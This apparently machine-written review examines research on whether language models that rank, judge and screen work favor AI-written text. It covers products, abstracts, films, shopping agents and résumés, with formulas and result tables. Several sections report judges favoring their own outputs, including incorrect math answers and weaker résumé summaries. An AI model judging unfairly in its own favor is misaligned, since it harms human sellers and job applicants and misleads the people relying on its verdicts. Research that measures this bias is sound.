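# Do language models favor AI-written content when they rank, judge and curate?

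## What AI curators do and how a preference for machine-made work is measured

Large language models are programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, summarize and answer questions. People and companies also use them, along with smaller related models, as curators that choose which of many items deserve attention. Much of what these curators sort is made by other models. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) describes job applicants who polish their résumés with the same kind of tool that employers use to screen them. It describes the same overlap on social media, where models help to write and moderate posts, and in academic peer review. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether curators favor machine-made work over human work of equal merit. The main difficulty in these tests is establishing that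 the works being compared are equally good.

AI curators have several roles. A selector chooses between options, as when a shopper asks an assistant which of two kettles to buy. A judge scores or compares work for quality, as when a school uses one to mark essays. A retriever ranks documents, images or videos by their estimated relevance to a query, and many search engines use one. A recommender usually has no query, and ranks items by a prediction of what a particular person will watch or buy, as in the feed of a video app.

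Shopping gives some idea of how much authority people give AI curators. For now, AI mostly advises, and a person makes the purchase. Bisaha (2026), in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*, cited a National Retail Federation figure that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted generative AI with transactions. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reported that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, compared with $40 billion in total payments over the same period a year earlier.

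### Selection share and selection odds

In the simplest experiment, a model chooses between an AI-made item and a human-made one. Researchers repeat this over many pairs and calculate the selection share, the fraction of valid comparisons in which the model chooses the AI-made option. Models sometimes name neither option, and researchers drop those answers as invalid. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) describes three runs of a single comparison in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, chose between film summaries. As the number of invalid answers rose from 22 to 94 to 142, the last being more than a quarter of the trials, the share for the AI-written summaries rose from 54% to 66% to 70%.

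Selection odds are the share divided by one minus the share, so 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5 and 90% to odds of 9. Odds are useful near the ends of the scale, where the share has little room left to move. A change from 50% to 60% and a change from 90% to about 93% both multiply the odds by 1.5. Xu and colleagues report another quantity, the rate at which a model selects its own version minus the rate at which it selects the alternative. In a forced choice between two options with share *s*, that gap equals 2*s* − 1, so a gap of 60 points means a share of 80%.

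### Three preferences that look alike

A model that picks AI-written text 80% of the time may have any of three preferences. A general preference means it chooses text by any language model over comparable human text more often than a fair baseline would. An own-model preference means it favors its own output over other models' output of equal quality. A same-family preference means it gives that extra favor to related models, such as others by the same developer. A writer can catch up by using any chatbot if the preference is general, but has to guess which model will do the reading if the model prefers its own output.

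The invented figures below include all three. Developer A makes models A1 and A2, and developer B makes B1. Each cell gives the selection share, in percent, when the selector at the top chooses between a human text and a version by the model at the left. The people in the last column do not know the source of either text.

| Generator | Selector A1 | Selector A2 | Selector B1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
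| A1 | 80 | 70 | 65 | 50 |
| A2 | 70 | 80 | 65 | 50 |
| B1 | 75 | 75 | 90 | 60 |

People choose A1's text half the time, and the unrelated selector B1 chooses it 65% of the time. That 15-point difference is the general preference. A2, made by the same developer as A1, chooses it 70% of the time, and the five points over B1 are the same-family preference. A1 chooses its own text 80% of the time, which is 15 points more than B1 and 10 more than A2, and that excess is the own-model preference.

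Reading down a column is misleading because some models write more appealing text than others. B1 writes the most appealing text in this example, since even people choose it 60% of the time. Selector B1 therefore appears to favor itself over A1 by 25 points (90 against 65), while selector A1 appears to favor itself over B1 by only five (80 against 75). But both selectors choose their own text 15 points more often than an unrelated selector does.

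Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found this problem in real data in *Who Judges Matters*. They had four families of downloadable models judge one another's answers, with no judge scoring its own. When they compared one judge's scores for different families' texts, Qwen, the strongest writer, seemed to favor its family by 16 points, and Yi, the weakest, seemed not to favor its family at all. When they compared different judges' scores for the same family's text, Qwen and Yi each showed a same-family preference of 7.6 points, and the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4.

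*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a model ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer more favorably than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect.

Żatuchin puts the logic of such a table into one equation:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

Here *y* is the share of trials in which selector *j* picks generator *i*'s text over the human one. *μ* is the overall level, *a* is how attractive a generator's text is to all selectors, *b* is how readily a selector picks text from any model, and *e* is noise. The own-model preference *γ* applies only when the generator and selector are the same model. Another term can be added for pairs from the same developer.

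However, comparing models with one another can't detect a preference for machine prose that they all share. If every model on the panel favors machine prose, that preference cancels out when one judge is the baseline for another. These comparisons can still show whether a model favors its own writing or that of its model family, but measuring a general preference requires a standard from outside the models.

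### When a high share is not a bias

Readers need the column for people to interpret the 65% in the table, because the AI version might simply be clearer or more accurate. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) raises this objection to the usual measure of own-model preference, which subtracts the scores a judge gives other models' answers from the scores it gives its own. An unbiased judge that writes better answers than its rivals would also get a positive result. Researchers have several ways to address this problem, but all of them rely on assumptions.

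The most direct method is a human baseline, in which people who do not know the source make the same comparison and researchers record how often they choose the AI-made option. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) used this method in *AI–AI bias*, an experiment on products, paper abstracts and films. Models chose products with descriptions by GPT-4 (an OpenAI model from 2023) 89% of the time, and people chose them 36% of the time, a difference of 53 percentage points, or a factor of about 14 in selection odds. Treating this gap as bias assumes that any real merit the prose signals would sway people too, so that their choices set an upper limit on what quality can explain. That assumption is plausible for a simple product such as a kettle, but less secure where a model might catch an error that a hurried reader misses. The baseline also came from only 13 research assistants, six for each type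 of item.

The readers also must not know whether a person or an AI wrote each text. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), raters had little preference between human and AI text when neither was labeled. With labels, they preferred the text labeled "Human Generated", even when the experimenters had swapped the labels.

A deeper objection is that people may be the wrong standard when the reader is a machine. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) accept that one could describe the product result as models communicating more effectively with other models than humans do. They answer that human sellers face the same risk under that description.

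Matched content controls for differences in substance by giving both options the same facts. Xu and colleagues removed the summary paragraph from each human résumé, had a model write a new one from the rest of the document, and kept its length within the usual human range. The two versions then describe the same candidate in different words. This method assumes that the rewriting neither adds nor loses information, and that wording should not affect the choice. The second assumption is debatable for résumés, since an employer may value clear writing, and it fails for short stories, because wording is essential to a story's quality.

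Some tasks have answers that a researcher can check. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, gave judges pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks, with one solution in each pair written by the judge itself. They then looked at the pairs in which exactly one solution was correct. Self-preference in these pairs counts as legitimate if the judge's own solution is correct and harmful if it is wrong. The rate of harmful self-preference depends heavily on the denominator. On mathematics, when the largest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own solution in such a pair, that solution was correct about 97% of the time. But in the pairs where its own solution was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time. The method assumes that quality is only a matter of correctness, and it can't be applied directly to essays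 or product descriptions, which have no answer key.

That leaves statistical controls. *Beyond the Surface* subtracts an independent "gold" score from the score a judge gives its own answer. Subtraction has a weakness, which Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, point out in methods of this type: a judge that is lenient with everyone will look biased toward itself. Their own regression separates the two:

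$$\text{judge's score} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own}] + \lambda\,[\text{family}] + \eta_d + \varepsilon$$

*S* is the average human score for the same answer, *δ* is the leniency of judge *j*, and *β* measures how closely its scores track the human ones. *α* is a constant, *η* adjusts for the dimension under assessment, such as helpfulness, and *ε* is error. *γ* is what the judge adds to the scores of its own answers, and *λ* is what it adds for other members of its family. The method assumes that human scores are an unbiased measure of quality and that humans and the judge otherwise have the same tastes. If a judge liked long answers more than people do, and its own answers were short, the regression could miss a real self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues added a control for length and their estimates barely changed, but researchers can only control for traits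 they have measured. Xu and colleagues face the same limit when they model the log of the selection odds while controlling for features such as word count, tone and grammar. Partly for that reason, they also had 18 people compare résumés blind.

### Position bias

Models also choose options by their position in the list, which can make a preference for AI text look weaker than it is. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical model that picks the first option 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases. If the experimenter runs every pair in both orders, the model picks the AI text 98% of the time (80% + 18%) when it comes first and 18% of the time when it comes second. The average is 58%, which looks like a mild preference, even though the model picks the AI text 90% of the time when it chooses by content.

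More generally, if a model takes the first option by habit in a fraction *f* of cases and otherwise picks the AI text with share *s*, the observed share over both orders is *f*/2 + (1 − *f*)*s*. Running both orders keeps the habit from favoring either side, but it pulls every result toward 50%. The pull can be large. In the runs of the Laurito experiment that recorded position, Żatuchin found that order decided anywhere from 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%. (Żatuchin discloses a business that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands; the underlying counts are public.)

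Awuni and colleagues test whether noise alone can explain why judges reverse their verdicts when the order of the two options is swapped. A judge with a stable but noisy preference, which picks its favorite with probability *p* each time, would reverse with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. Their judges reversed on 55.4% of pairs, and the Gemma judge on 78.8%, so noise alone cannot explain the reversals. Keeping only the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders raised the average same-family preference from 6.7 points to 21.1. Awuni and colleagues do not call the higher figure a correction, because the remaining pairs are a different mix and more of them come from the judges that reversed less often.

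### Preference without a goal

One more measure recurs in work on causes. Perplexity expresses how surprising a text is to a given language model. For a text *d* of |*d*| words, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, compute it as

$$\mathrm{PPL}(d) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|d|}\sum_{i=1}^{|d|}\log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right)$$

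where *p* is the probability that the model gives each word in light of the words before it. A model that gave every word a one-in-twenty chance would have a perplexity of 20. Low values mean predictable text, and models tend to find their relatives' writing predictable: the average word probabilities in Awuni and colleagues' data correspond to a perplexity of about 2 for answers from the judge's own family and about 4 for the rest.

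A curator can favor machine-made work without having that goal or recognizing the work as machine-made. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, questioned whether the models in the Laurito experiment responded to AI authorship, since no label disclosed it. Kulveit and colleagues replied that a reaction to the regularities of AI style would harm human writers just the same. Ordinary training can produce such a reaction. Huang and colleagues found that passages human annotators had marked as relevant to search queries had lower perplexity, on average, than the rest of the collection, and AI-written passages have lower perplexity than their human counterparts. Three retrievers they trained on those labels all shifted toward AI text, although the labels concerned only relevance. Perplexity is only one sign of the shortcut the retrievers learned,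 and its correlation with their scores was weak. Curators influence which work finds readers and buyers, and therefore which work other people imitate. A small preference, repeated over many rounds of selection, could move a culture toward machine-made work even if nobody intended it.

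## Experiments in which models choose between human and AI descriptions

Laurito and colleagues based the design of their product experiment on research into hiring discrimination. In a 2007 study, the economists Carlsson and Rooth sent Swedish employers identical job applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names, so any difference in response had to come from the name. Laurito and colleagues kept the product the same and varied whether a human or an AI described it, without telling the model who wrote each description.

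The experiments used 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The human descriptions were the site's product listings, the papers' abstracts and plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models each wrote a competing description of every item: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three models that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. The same five models then chose between the human and AI descriptions, giving 25 pairings of writer and selector for each type of item.

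### How the models wrote and chose

For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the human listing to a structured list of features with no prose. The writing model worked from this list and the product's title, without seeing the human listing. An early draft by Laurito and colleagues quotes the prompt, which asked for an advertising description and added "Make it attractive to buyers". In trial runs this led to overstated copy, so they also tried a plainer request for a product listing, without the title. Most selectors in the draft still preferred the AI text.

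To write the abstracts, each model received the full paper with its abstract removed. The models wrote two to three times as much as the human authors until the experimenters asked for a similar length. For the films, the prompt gave only a title and a year, and the model wrote the plot summary from memory. The human and AI summaries of a film may therefore contain different facts, which makes the film comparison less controlled than the product comparison.

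The selection prompt for products described the model as an adviser to a client who wanted a decision. The model had to recommend one option even if the products were "more or less functionally identical". For papers, it had to choose which one would be more appropriate to include in a literature review, and for films, which one to recommend for purchase. The model answered in free text, and a separate query extracted its choice. The experiments presented every pair in both orders.

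### Results for products, abstracts and films

The table gives the published shares for the two writers whose texts people also judged. The last column is the models' selection odds divided by the people's.

| Writer | Item | Models chose AI text | People chose AI text | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% | 53 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | Abstracts | 78% | 61% | 17 | 2.3 |
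| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% | 12 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% | 37 | 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Abstracts | 60% | 49% | 11 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% | −1 | 1.0 |

Żatuchin recalculated these results in 2026 from the experiment's public counts of 21,828 valid choices and matched every published value. On products, individual selectors chose GPT-4's text between 77% and 95% of the time and GPT-3.5's between 55% and 76%. The lowest rates were still 41 points above the human rate for GPT-4's text and 26 points above it for GPT-3.5's. Selectors preferred AI text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. Over all 25 pairings, the average share for AI text was about 78% on products, 61% on abstracts and 63% on films. These averages have no human baseline because people did not judge the three downloadable models' writing.

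The available human baseline is limited because it comes from 13 research assistants recruited through an online job board, not from shoppers or scientists choosing for themselves. The assistants could also state no preference, and the result depends on how those answers are counted. In the early draft's counts for GPT-3.5's product text, they chose the AI version 94 times and the human version 185 times, and had no preference 42 times. The draft and the published paper both report an AI share of 29%, which includes the 42 in the denominator. Excluding them raises the share to 34%, a fairer comparison because the models' shares exclude invalid answers. This five-point change matters little for product text, where the gap between model and human preferences is 37 points. For GPT-3.5's abstracts, however, the same change to the draft's counts raises the human assistants' AI share by more than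 seven points, and the published gap is only 11.

Other people might also have liked the AI product text better. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people chose among ads written by humans and by a language model, each tailored to either openness or neuroticism. The model's ads received 51% of the clicks. The human ad got more clicks than the AI ad for openness (32% against 26%), but fewer for neuroticism (17% against 25%). The products and prompts differ from those in the Laurito experiment, so the 51% can't directly replace the 36% found there. But if people had chosen GPT-4's product text half the time in that experiment, the gap would still have been 39 points.

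The abstract results are weaker evidence of bias than the product results. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so part of the models' 78% probably reflects better abstracts. An abstract is also part of the paper. As Laurito and colleagues pointed out in their draft, its style is a sample of the paper's style, and a reader may reasonably expect a clear abstract to introduce a clear paper. A product listing is not a sample of the product. In the experiment the inference would have been wrong, since a model had written only the abstract, but the selector had no way to know that. In the draft, Laurito and colleagues called the abstract result inconclusive on discrimination, but in the published version they count the gap between models and people as evidence of bias even where people lean the same way.

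Position bias makes the result for any single pairing unreliable. In the 27 runs for which Żatuchin found a record of which option came first, the selector took the first option between 11% and 92% of the time. Excluding the items decided by order changed a pairing's share for the AI text by 14.5 points on average and by 42 points at most. When Llama judged its own product descriptions, order decided 72% of the items. Llama chose the AI text 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time on items where it gave the same answer in both orders. Position bias also varied between runs. GPT-3.5 took the first film summary 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day. Averages over several selectors are more trustworthy, and position bias is more likely to have shrunk the product result than to have produced it.

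### Whether choosing a product by its prose is irrational

Laurito and colleagues argue that the product result shows a defect in the models' reasoning. The prompt asks the model to choose between products, not pieces of writing, and both descriptions are based on the same features. A model that favors the AI description must therefore be either treating AI style as evidence of a better product or favoring that style for reasons unrelated to the client's needs. They presume that either would be a fault, but say further evidence could overturn this presumption.

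The forced choice alone can't show that a preference for AI-written descriptions harms the client. Both descriptions refer to the same product, so the client is equally well off either way, and the prompt requires the model to choose one. Consistently choosing the AI-written description under these conditions isn't irrational. The preference would do harm only if it outweighed a real difference in price or quality, and the experiment included no such differences.

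A model can also choose one option almost every time and have only a weak preference for it. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, gave models pairs of headphones or coffee machines with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and added one sentence of marketing to one of the two, such as a claim that it was a bestseller. They then raised the price of that product until the models chose it only half the time. The experiment covered 113,472 trials with seven models. In six test conditions, such as pairings of one model with one sentence, models chose the marketed product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increases that cancelled this preference ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. At equal prices, models chose a product less often when the sentence said how many buyers keep it than when it warned of low stock, but the sentence about buyers took a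 larger price increase to cancel.

Buecheler and colleagues did not measure how large a price difference would offset the preference for AI-written descriptions. The 89% result for GPT-4's product text could therefore reflect a strong preference that would make shoppers pay substantially more, or a weak one that a small discount on the human-described product would reverse.

Better evidence shows that promotional language can lead models to make serious mistakes. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) describes tests with AI agents that choose software tools from a public directory, where each provider writes its own listing. All five models in an exploratory study favored sales copy over a neutral description. Agents gave checkable claims no more weight than empty praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". When praise appeared beside a numeric limit written in prose, it drew agents toward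 tools that could not do the job. This is a clear failure, but it is caused by praise, which a human can write as easily as a model can.

Praise might also explain part of the Laurito result, since the prompt asked for copy that would attract buyers. But the early draft used a plainer prompt without that request, and most selectors still preferred the AI text, which suggests that praise isn't the full explanation.

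Laurito and colleagues defend their claim of irrationality by comparing the models' choices with people's, which assumes that honest signals of quality would sway people too. In the draft, they allowed that models might be "superhuman" shoppers who notice what people miss, but thought this unlikely. The comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that models and people judged the listings by different criteria. To show that the models' criteria are worse, an experimenter would have to make the models choose between an AI description of an inferior or more expensive product and a human description of a better one.

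Yu raised a related objection in a published letter. Human text, especially by amateurs, might look less polished even when its substance is the same, so part of the preference could reflect a real difference in quality. Yu recommended adding expert human texts or controlling for prose quality. Kulveit and colleagues replied that much of the human text was already expert work, because sellers often hire professionals to write listings and researchers put considerable effort into abstracts. Only the film summaries came from volunteers. This reply is most convincing for products, where the assistants preferred the human text, and less so for abstracts and films, where people also preferred GPT-4's versions.

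Yu also suggested that models trained to imitate effective communication might prefer it for its efficiency, not out of prejudice. If so, it is unclear whether to correct the models or give more people help from AI. Kulveit and colleagues described the preference as a possible "halo effect", in which a familiar style leads a model to rate whatever the text describes more highly. Both agreed that answering the question requires larger and more varied groups of human judges.

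The experiment also does not show whether the models disfavor human writing because it is human. Human prose sometimes contains signs of the writer's class, race or nationality that AI prose may lack. Laurito and colleagues note that a familiar social bias against those signs could explain some of the preference for AI text.

### Shopping agents and rewritten listings

Real shoppers compare different products and consider more than the description. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store to study such choices. An AI agent sees a page of eight products in two rows of four, with prices, ratings and reviews, and adds one to its cart. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all newer than the models in the Laurito experiment.

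For each of eight product categories, the experimenters recorded what an agent bought in 200 trials. They then picked one product and gave a second model that product's features, a picture of the page and every competitor's sales. This "seller" model was told to suggest changes to the product's description to make it appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The agent then repeated the 200 trials with the products in the same positions and only that description changed.

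The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. With eight products on the page, the average share is 12.5%, so these are sizable gains for a change of wording. The gains varied widely. The change was not statistically significant in three-quarters of the category-model combinations, but a mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 and a phone cover gained 23.6 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

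Allouah and colleagues did not test how people respond to the new descriptions, and they did not ask a human copywriter to revise the same listings with the same sales data. Any well-informed revision could have produced the gains, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The results are therefore evidence that wording matters to AI shoppers, but only weak evidence that AI shoppers favor wording written by AI.

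Other features of the page mattered more. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to about 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its chance about fivefold, from 4.5%. But when one listing had a rating 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time.

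*E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests product rankings with the newest models of these experiments. The study turned posts from an online forum about durable goods into detailed shopping requests and matched each with ten Amazon listings. One model ranked the ten listings. Another model, which did not see the request, then rewrote one listing, following a one-sentence instruction to help it rank higher with language models. The first model then ranked all ten again. The table shows the average number of places the rewritten listing gained over 2,000 requests. Each column is a ranking model and each row is a rewriting model, except the bottom row, which averages the seven rewriters.

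| Rewriter | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.41 | +0.65 | +0.13 | +0.87 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.20 | +0.72 | +0.45 | +0.77 | +1.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.26 | −0.26 | +0.23 | +0.59 | +1.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.27 | −0.05 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.40 | −0.49 | −0.44 | −0.41 | −0.07 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.05 | +0.14 | −0.09 | +0.30 | +0.49 |
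| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.35 | +0.22 | +0.15 | +0.31 | +0.75 |
| Average | −0.03 | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.34 | +0.64 |

AI rewrites ranked lower than the originals in 14 of the 35 pairings. If these models strongly preferred AI text of any kind, nearly every number would be positive. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were close to neutral on average, and every ranking model placed rewrites by GPT-4o-mini, a small and older model, lower than the originals. Longer descriptions did not do noticeably better, so length does not explain the gains.

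Rewriting listings as advertisements had a larger effect in the other direction. Listings that GPT-4.1 rewrote this way lost between 1.2 and 2.3 places with every ranking model. The best of 15 simple prompts asked for the listing to be formatted like a language model's output, but it gained only 0.14 places on average. Bagga and colleagues then had a model improve the 15 prompts by trial and error. Most of the improved prompts ended up with similar advice, which was to stick to the facts, match the words a buyer would use and arrange the details so they are easy to scan.

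Advertising copy lost in E-GEO, which seems to conflict with *Advertising to Agents*, where praise swayed the agents. One likely reason is that E-GEO's ranking prompt also included an instruction to identify misleading or manipulative listings. If so, a short instruction may remove much of the advantage of sales language.

These results do not refute the Laurito findings, because the tasks are very different. In E-GEO, the ten products differ in how well they meet a buyer's stated needs, so style has less influence on the choice. A rewrite may also drop a detail the buyer wanted, and that omission could hide a preference for AI prose. The original listings come from a 2023 collection, and some may already contain AI text.

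None of these experiments tests the frontier models of late 2026. E-GEO uses the newest selectors, but they are at least a generation behind, and it has no human baseline. The 53-point gap in the Laurito experiment comes from models that date from 2024 or earlier, and no one appears to have repeated its comparison of human and AI descriptions with both newer models and a panel of people.

### The proposed gate tax

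Laurito and colleagues warn that a preference for AI prose could act as a "gate tax", in which people have to pay for access to a leading model to be considered fairly. People who can't or won't use AI would lose sales and opportunities, while those who pay would spend money without improving what they offer. If the preference also reflects bias against marginalized groups, it would do the most harm to people least able to afford that access.

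The size of the tax would depend on which model a seller needs. GPT-4's product text did much better than GPT-3.5's in the Laurito experiment, and in E-GEO a rewrite by a weak model was worse than no rewrite. Both results suggest that not every model is good enough. But Llama 4 Maverick, which sellers can download, improved the average rank with all five ranking models, so sellers don't always need the most expensive systems. Results from the mock store suggest that the tax would also be uneven, since most rewrites there made no significant difference and a few shifted a fifth of the market.

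These tests change one seller's listing at a time. If every seller rewrote their listings, much of the advantage would cancel out, because products gain share only at each other's expense. Sellers would still bear the cost of rewriting, and any who didn't rewrite would be worse off than before. Bagga and colleagues leave open whether this competition would stabilize or become an arms race, and whether it would make listings more informative.

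Laurito and colleagues also describe a more speculative future in which AI agents trade on their own account and people lack access to the best writing models. A preference for AI prose could then lead the agents to deal mostly with one another. People would lose business and capital, which could make it harder for them to compete later.

Competition may not eliminate a preference for AI-written descriptions. The economist Gary Becker argued that under perfect competition, employers who discriminate lose out over time because their prejudice costs them money. Laurito and colleagues cite later models in which market frictions allow discrimination to persist. A preference that only breaks ties could persist even without frictions, because the buyer loses nothing by it. It could still ruin a seller whose phone covers or mousepads are nearly identical to competing products, because that seller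 would lose almost every tie.

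## Experiments on résumé screening

When a selector breaks a tie between job applicants, one of them loses an interview. Xu and colleagues tested whether models that screen résumés favor text they generated themselves. They used résumés from LiveCareer, a résumé-building site, that job seekers had written before language models came into wide use. After removing those without a usable summary, they had 2,245 résumés from 24 occupations, including teacher, chef and engineer.

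The experiment changed only the summary, the short paragraph in which candidates describe themselves. Nine models each wrote a replacement of 30 to 80 words. Seven were ones an applicant or employer might use: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-turbo, and the downloadable Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral 7B. Xu and colleagues also included two very small versions of Llama to see whether the preference grows with a model's size.

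Xu and colleagues then used each model as a selector, giving it the human-written summary and its own in random order and asking which candidate's résumé was stronger. The prompt included no job posting, and it left out the rest of the résumé because that was the same in both versions.

### Statistical parity and equal opportunity

Xu and colleagues took their two measures from research on algorithmic fairness. Statistical parity requires a system to select members of two groups at the same rate. The groups are usually groups of people, such as men and women, but here they are résumés that the selector wrote and résumés that it did not. The bias of selector *f* is the difference between the two rates:

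$$\text{statistical parity bias}_f = P(Y'_f = 1 \mid S = 1) - P(Y'_f = 1 \mid S = 0)$$

*Y′* is 1 if the selector picks the résumé, and *S* is 1 if the selector wrote it. This measure can't separate bias from better writing. Equal opportunity addresses this by counting only the résumés that deserve to win:

$$\text{equal opportunity bias}_f = P(Y'_f = 1 \mid S = 1, Y = 1) - P(Y'_f = 1 \mid S = 0, Y = 1)$$

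*Y* is 1 if the résumé really is the better one of its pair. Nobody can observe that directly, so Xu and colleagues used two substitutes, which were the opinions of human raters and a regression. The regression estimates *β*, the amount that the selector's own authorship adds to the log of the selection odds after adjusting for measurable features of the text. They convert it to a bias as follows:

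$$\text{bias} = \frac{e^{\beta}}{1+e^{\beta}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta}}$$

The first fraction is the estimated share for the model's own summary when the two summaries match on every measured feature, and the second is the share for the human one. For GPT-4o, *β* is 2.305, which gives odds of about 10 to 1. GPT-4o would choose its own version about 91 times in 100 and the human one about 9 times, which is a bias of 82%. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, cite 67% to 82% as how often models favored their own résumés, but those are bias figures, and the corresponding shares are 83% to 91%.

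The table gives regression results for two versions of the experiment. In the main version, the model wrote a new summary from the rest of the résumé. In a later check, it polished the human-written summary instead. The shares, and the biases for polished summaries, come from applying the formula to the published coefficients.

| Selector | Bias, new summary | Share for own version | Bias, polished summary | Share for own version |
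|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 91% | 49 | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 89% | 69 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78 | 89% | 47 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 86% | 64 | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 84% | 54 | 77% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67 | 83% | 63 | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 64% | 26 | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 56% | 3 | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1 | 49% | −6 | 47% |

The preference is strong in the larger models and weak or absent in the small ones. Before the quality controls, eight of the nine models favored their own summaries, with biases of 26% to 98%, equivalent to shares of 63% to 99%. Xu and colleagues gave a range of 68% to 92% in an October 2025 conference abstract but lowered the upper end to 82% in their 2026 revision, so the exact size of the preference is less certain than its existence.

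### Whether the summaries were equally good

The main version has a flaw that the regression can't fully correct. The models wrote their summaries from the whole résumé, so they could include qualifications that the candidate had left out of the human summary. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the human summary mentions a friendly attitude and a talent for fixing network problems. GPT-4-turbo's version adds a degree from Ohio State University, fluency in Twi and top customer satisfaction ratings. A recruiter with the full résumé would find those facts whichever summary was at the top. The selector saw only the summaries, and its prompt told it to judge by relevance, skills and experience, so the AI version gave it more evidence in the candidate's favor.

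The regression controls for how closely the summary resembles the rest of the résumé, among other features, but not for the number of qualifications. Its 91% estimate is for a pair of summaries that match on every feature it controls for. If AI and human summaries rarely match that closely, the estimate is extrapolated from pairs that differ.

Having the model polish the human summary removes most of this problem. The prompt told it to improve the wording without adding skills, roles or achievements, or exaggerating the candidate's seniority. GPT-4o then chose its own version 74% of the time, down from 91%, and Qwen 73%, down from 89%. The rates for the other four large models fell less, and all six still chose their own version at least 73% of the time. Because the two versions contain nearly the same facts, this is the study's best evidence that wording alone affects the choice.

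The original and AI-polished summaries may not describe exactly the same qualifications. Llama 3.3 70B changed one candidate's being "motivated to maintain customer satisfaction" into a dedication to "delivering exceptional customer satisfaction". A polished summary might also be clearer than the original. The benchmark *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) uses a stricter procedure for AI polishing and other changes of presentation. An automatic check rejects any version that drops a required fact or adds an unsupported skill from the job's scoring criteria, and 505 of 510 versions passed.

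Xu and colleagues had their 18 human raters judge whether the AI summaries were better. Three raters worked on each of six comparisons and rated 30 pairs each, giving 90 judgments per comparison. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when the raters thought the human-written one was better.

However, the raters and the models did different tasks. Each rater had a link to the original résumé and chose the summary that represented it more effectively, while the models saw only the summaries and chose the stronger candidate. A rater might reasonably mark down a summary that crams in every credential, and a model might reasonably prefer it. Their disagreement is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it would be if both had done the same task.

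Pagan and colleagues tested how much model judges' scores for cover letters depend on whether the judges also see the résumé. Using 50 real résumés for each of ten jobs, they had 11 models write a cover letter for every candidate. Nine models then scored the applications from 1 to 10, sometimes with the letter alone and sometimes with the résumé as well. With the letter alone, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, 0.45 points above the average for all the writing models. With the résumé included, the largest advantage for any model's letters was 0.12 points. The study had no human-written letters, so it does not measure a preference for AI text over human text. But it suggests that style matters less when a model can read about the candidate's experience, and that the preferences Xu and colleagues found might shrink if the selectors saw complete résumés.

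### Own text or any model's text

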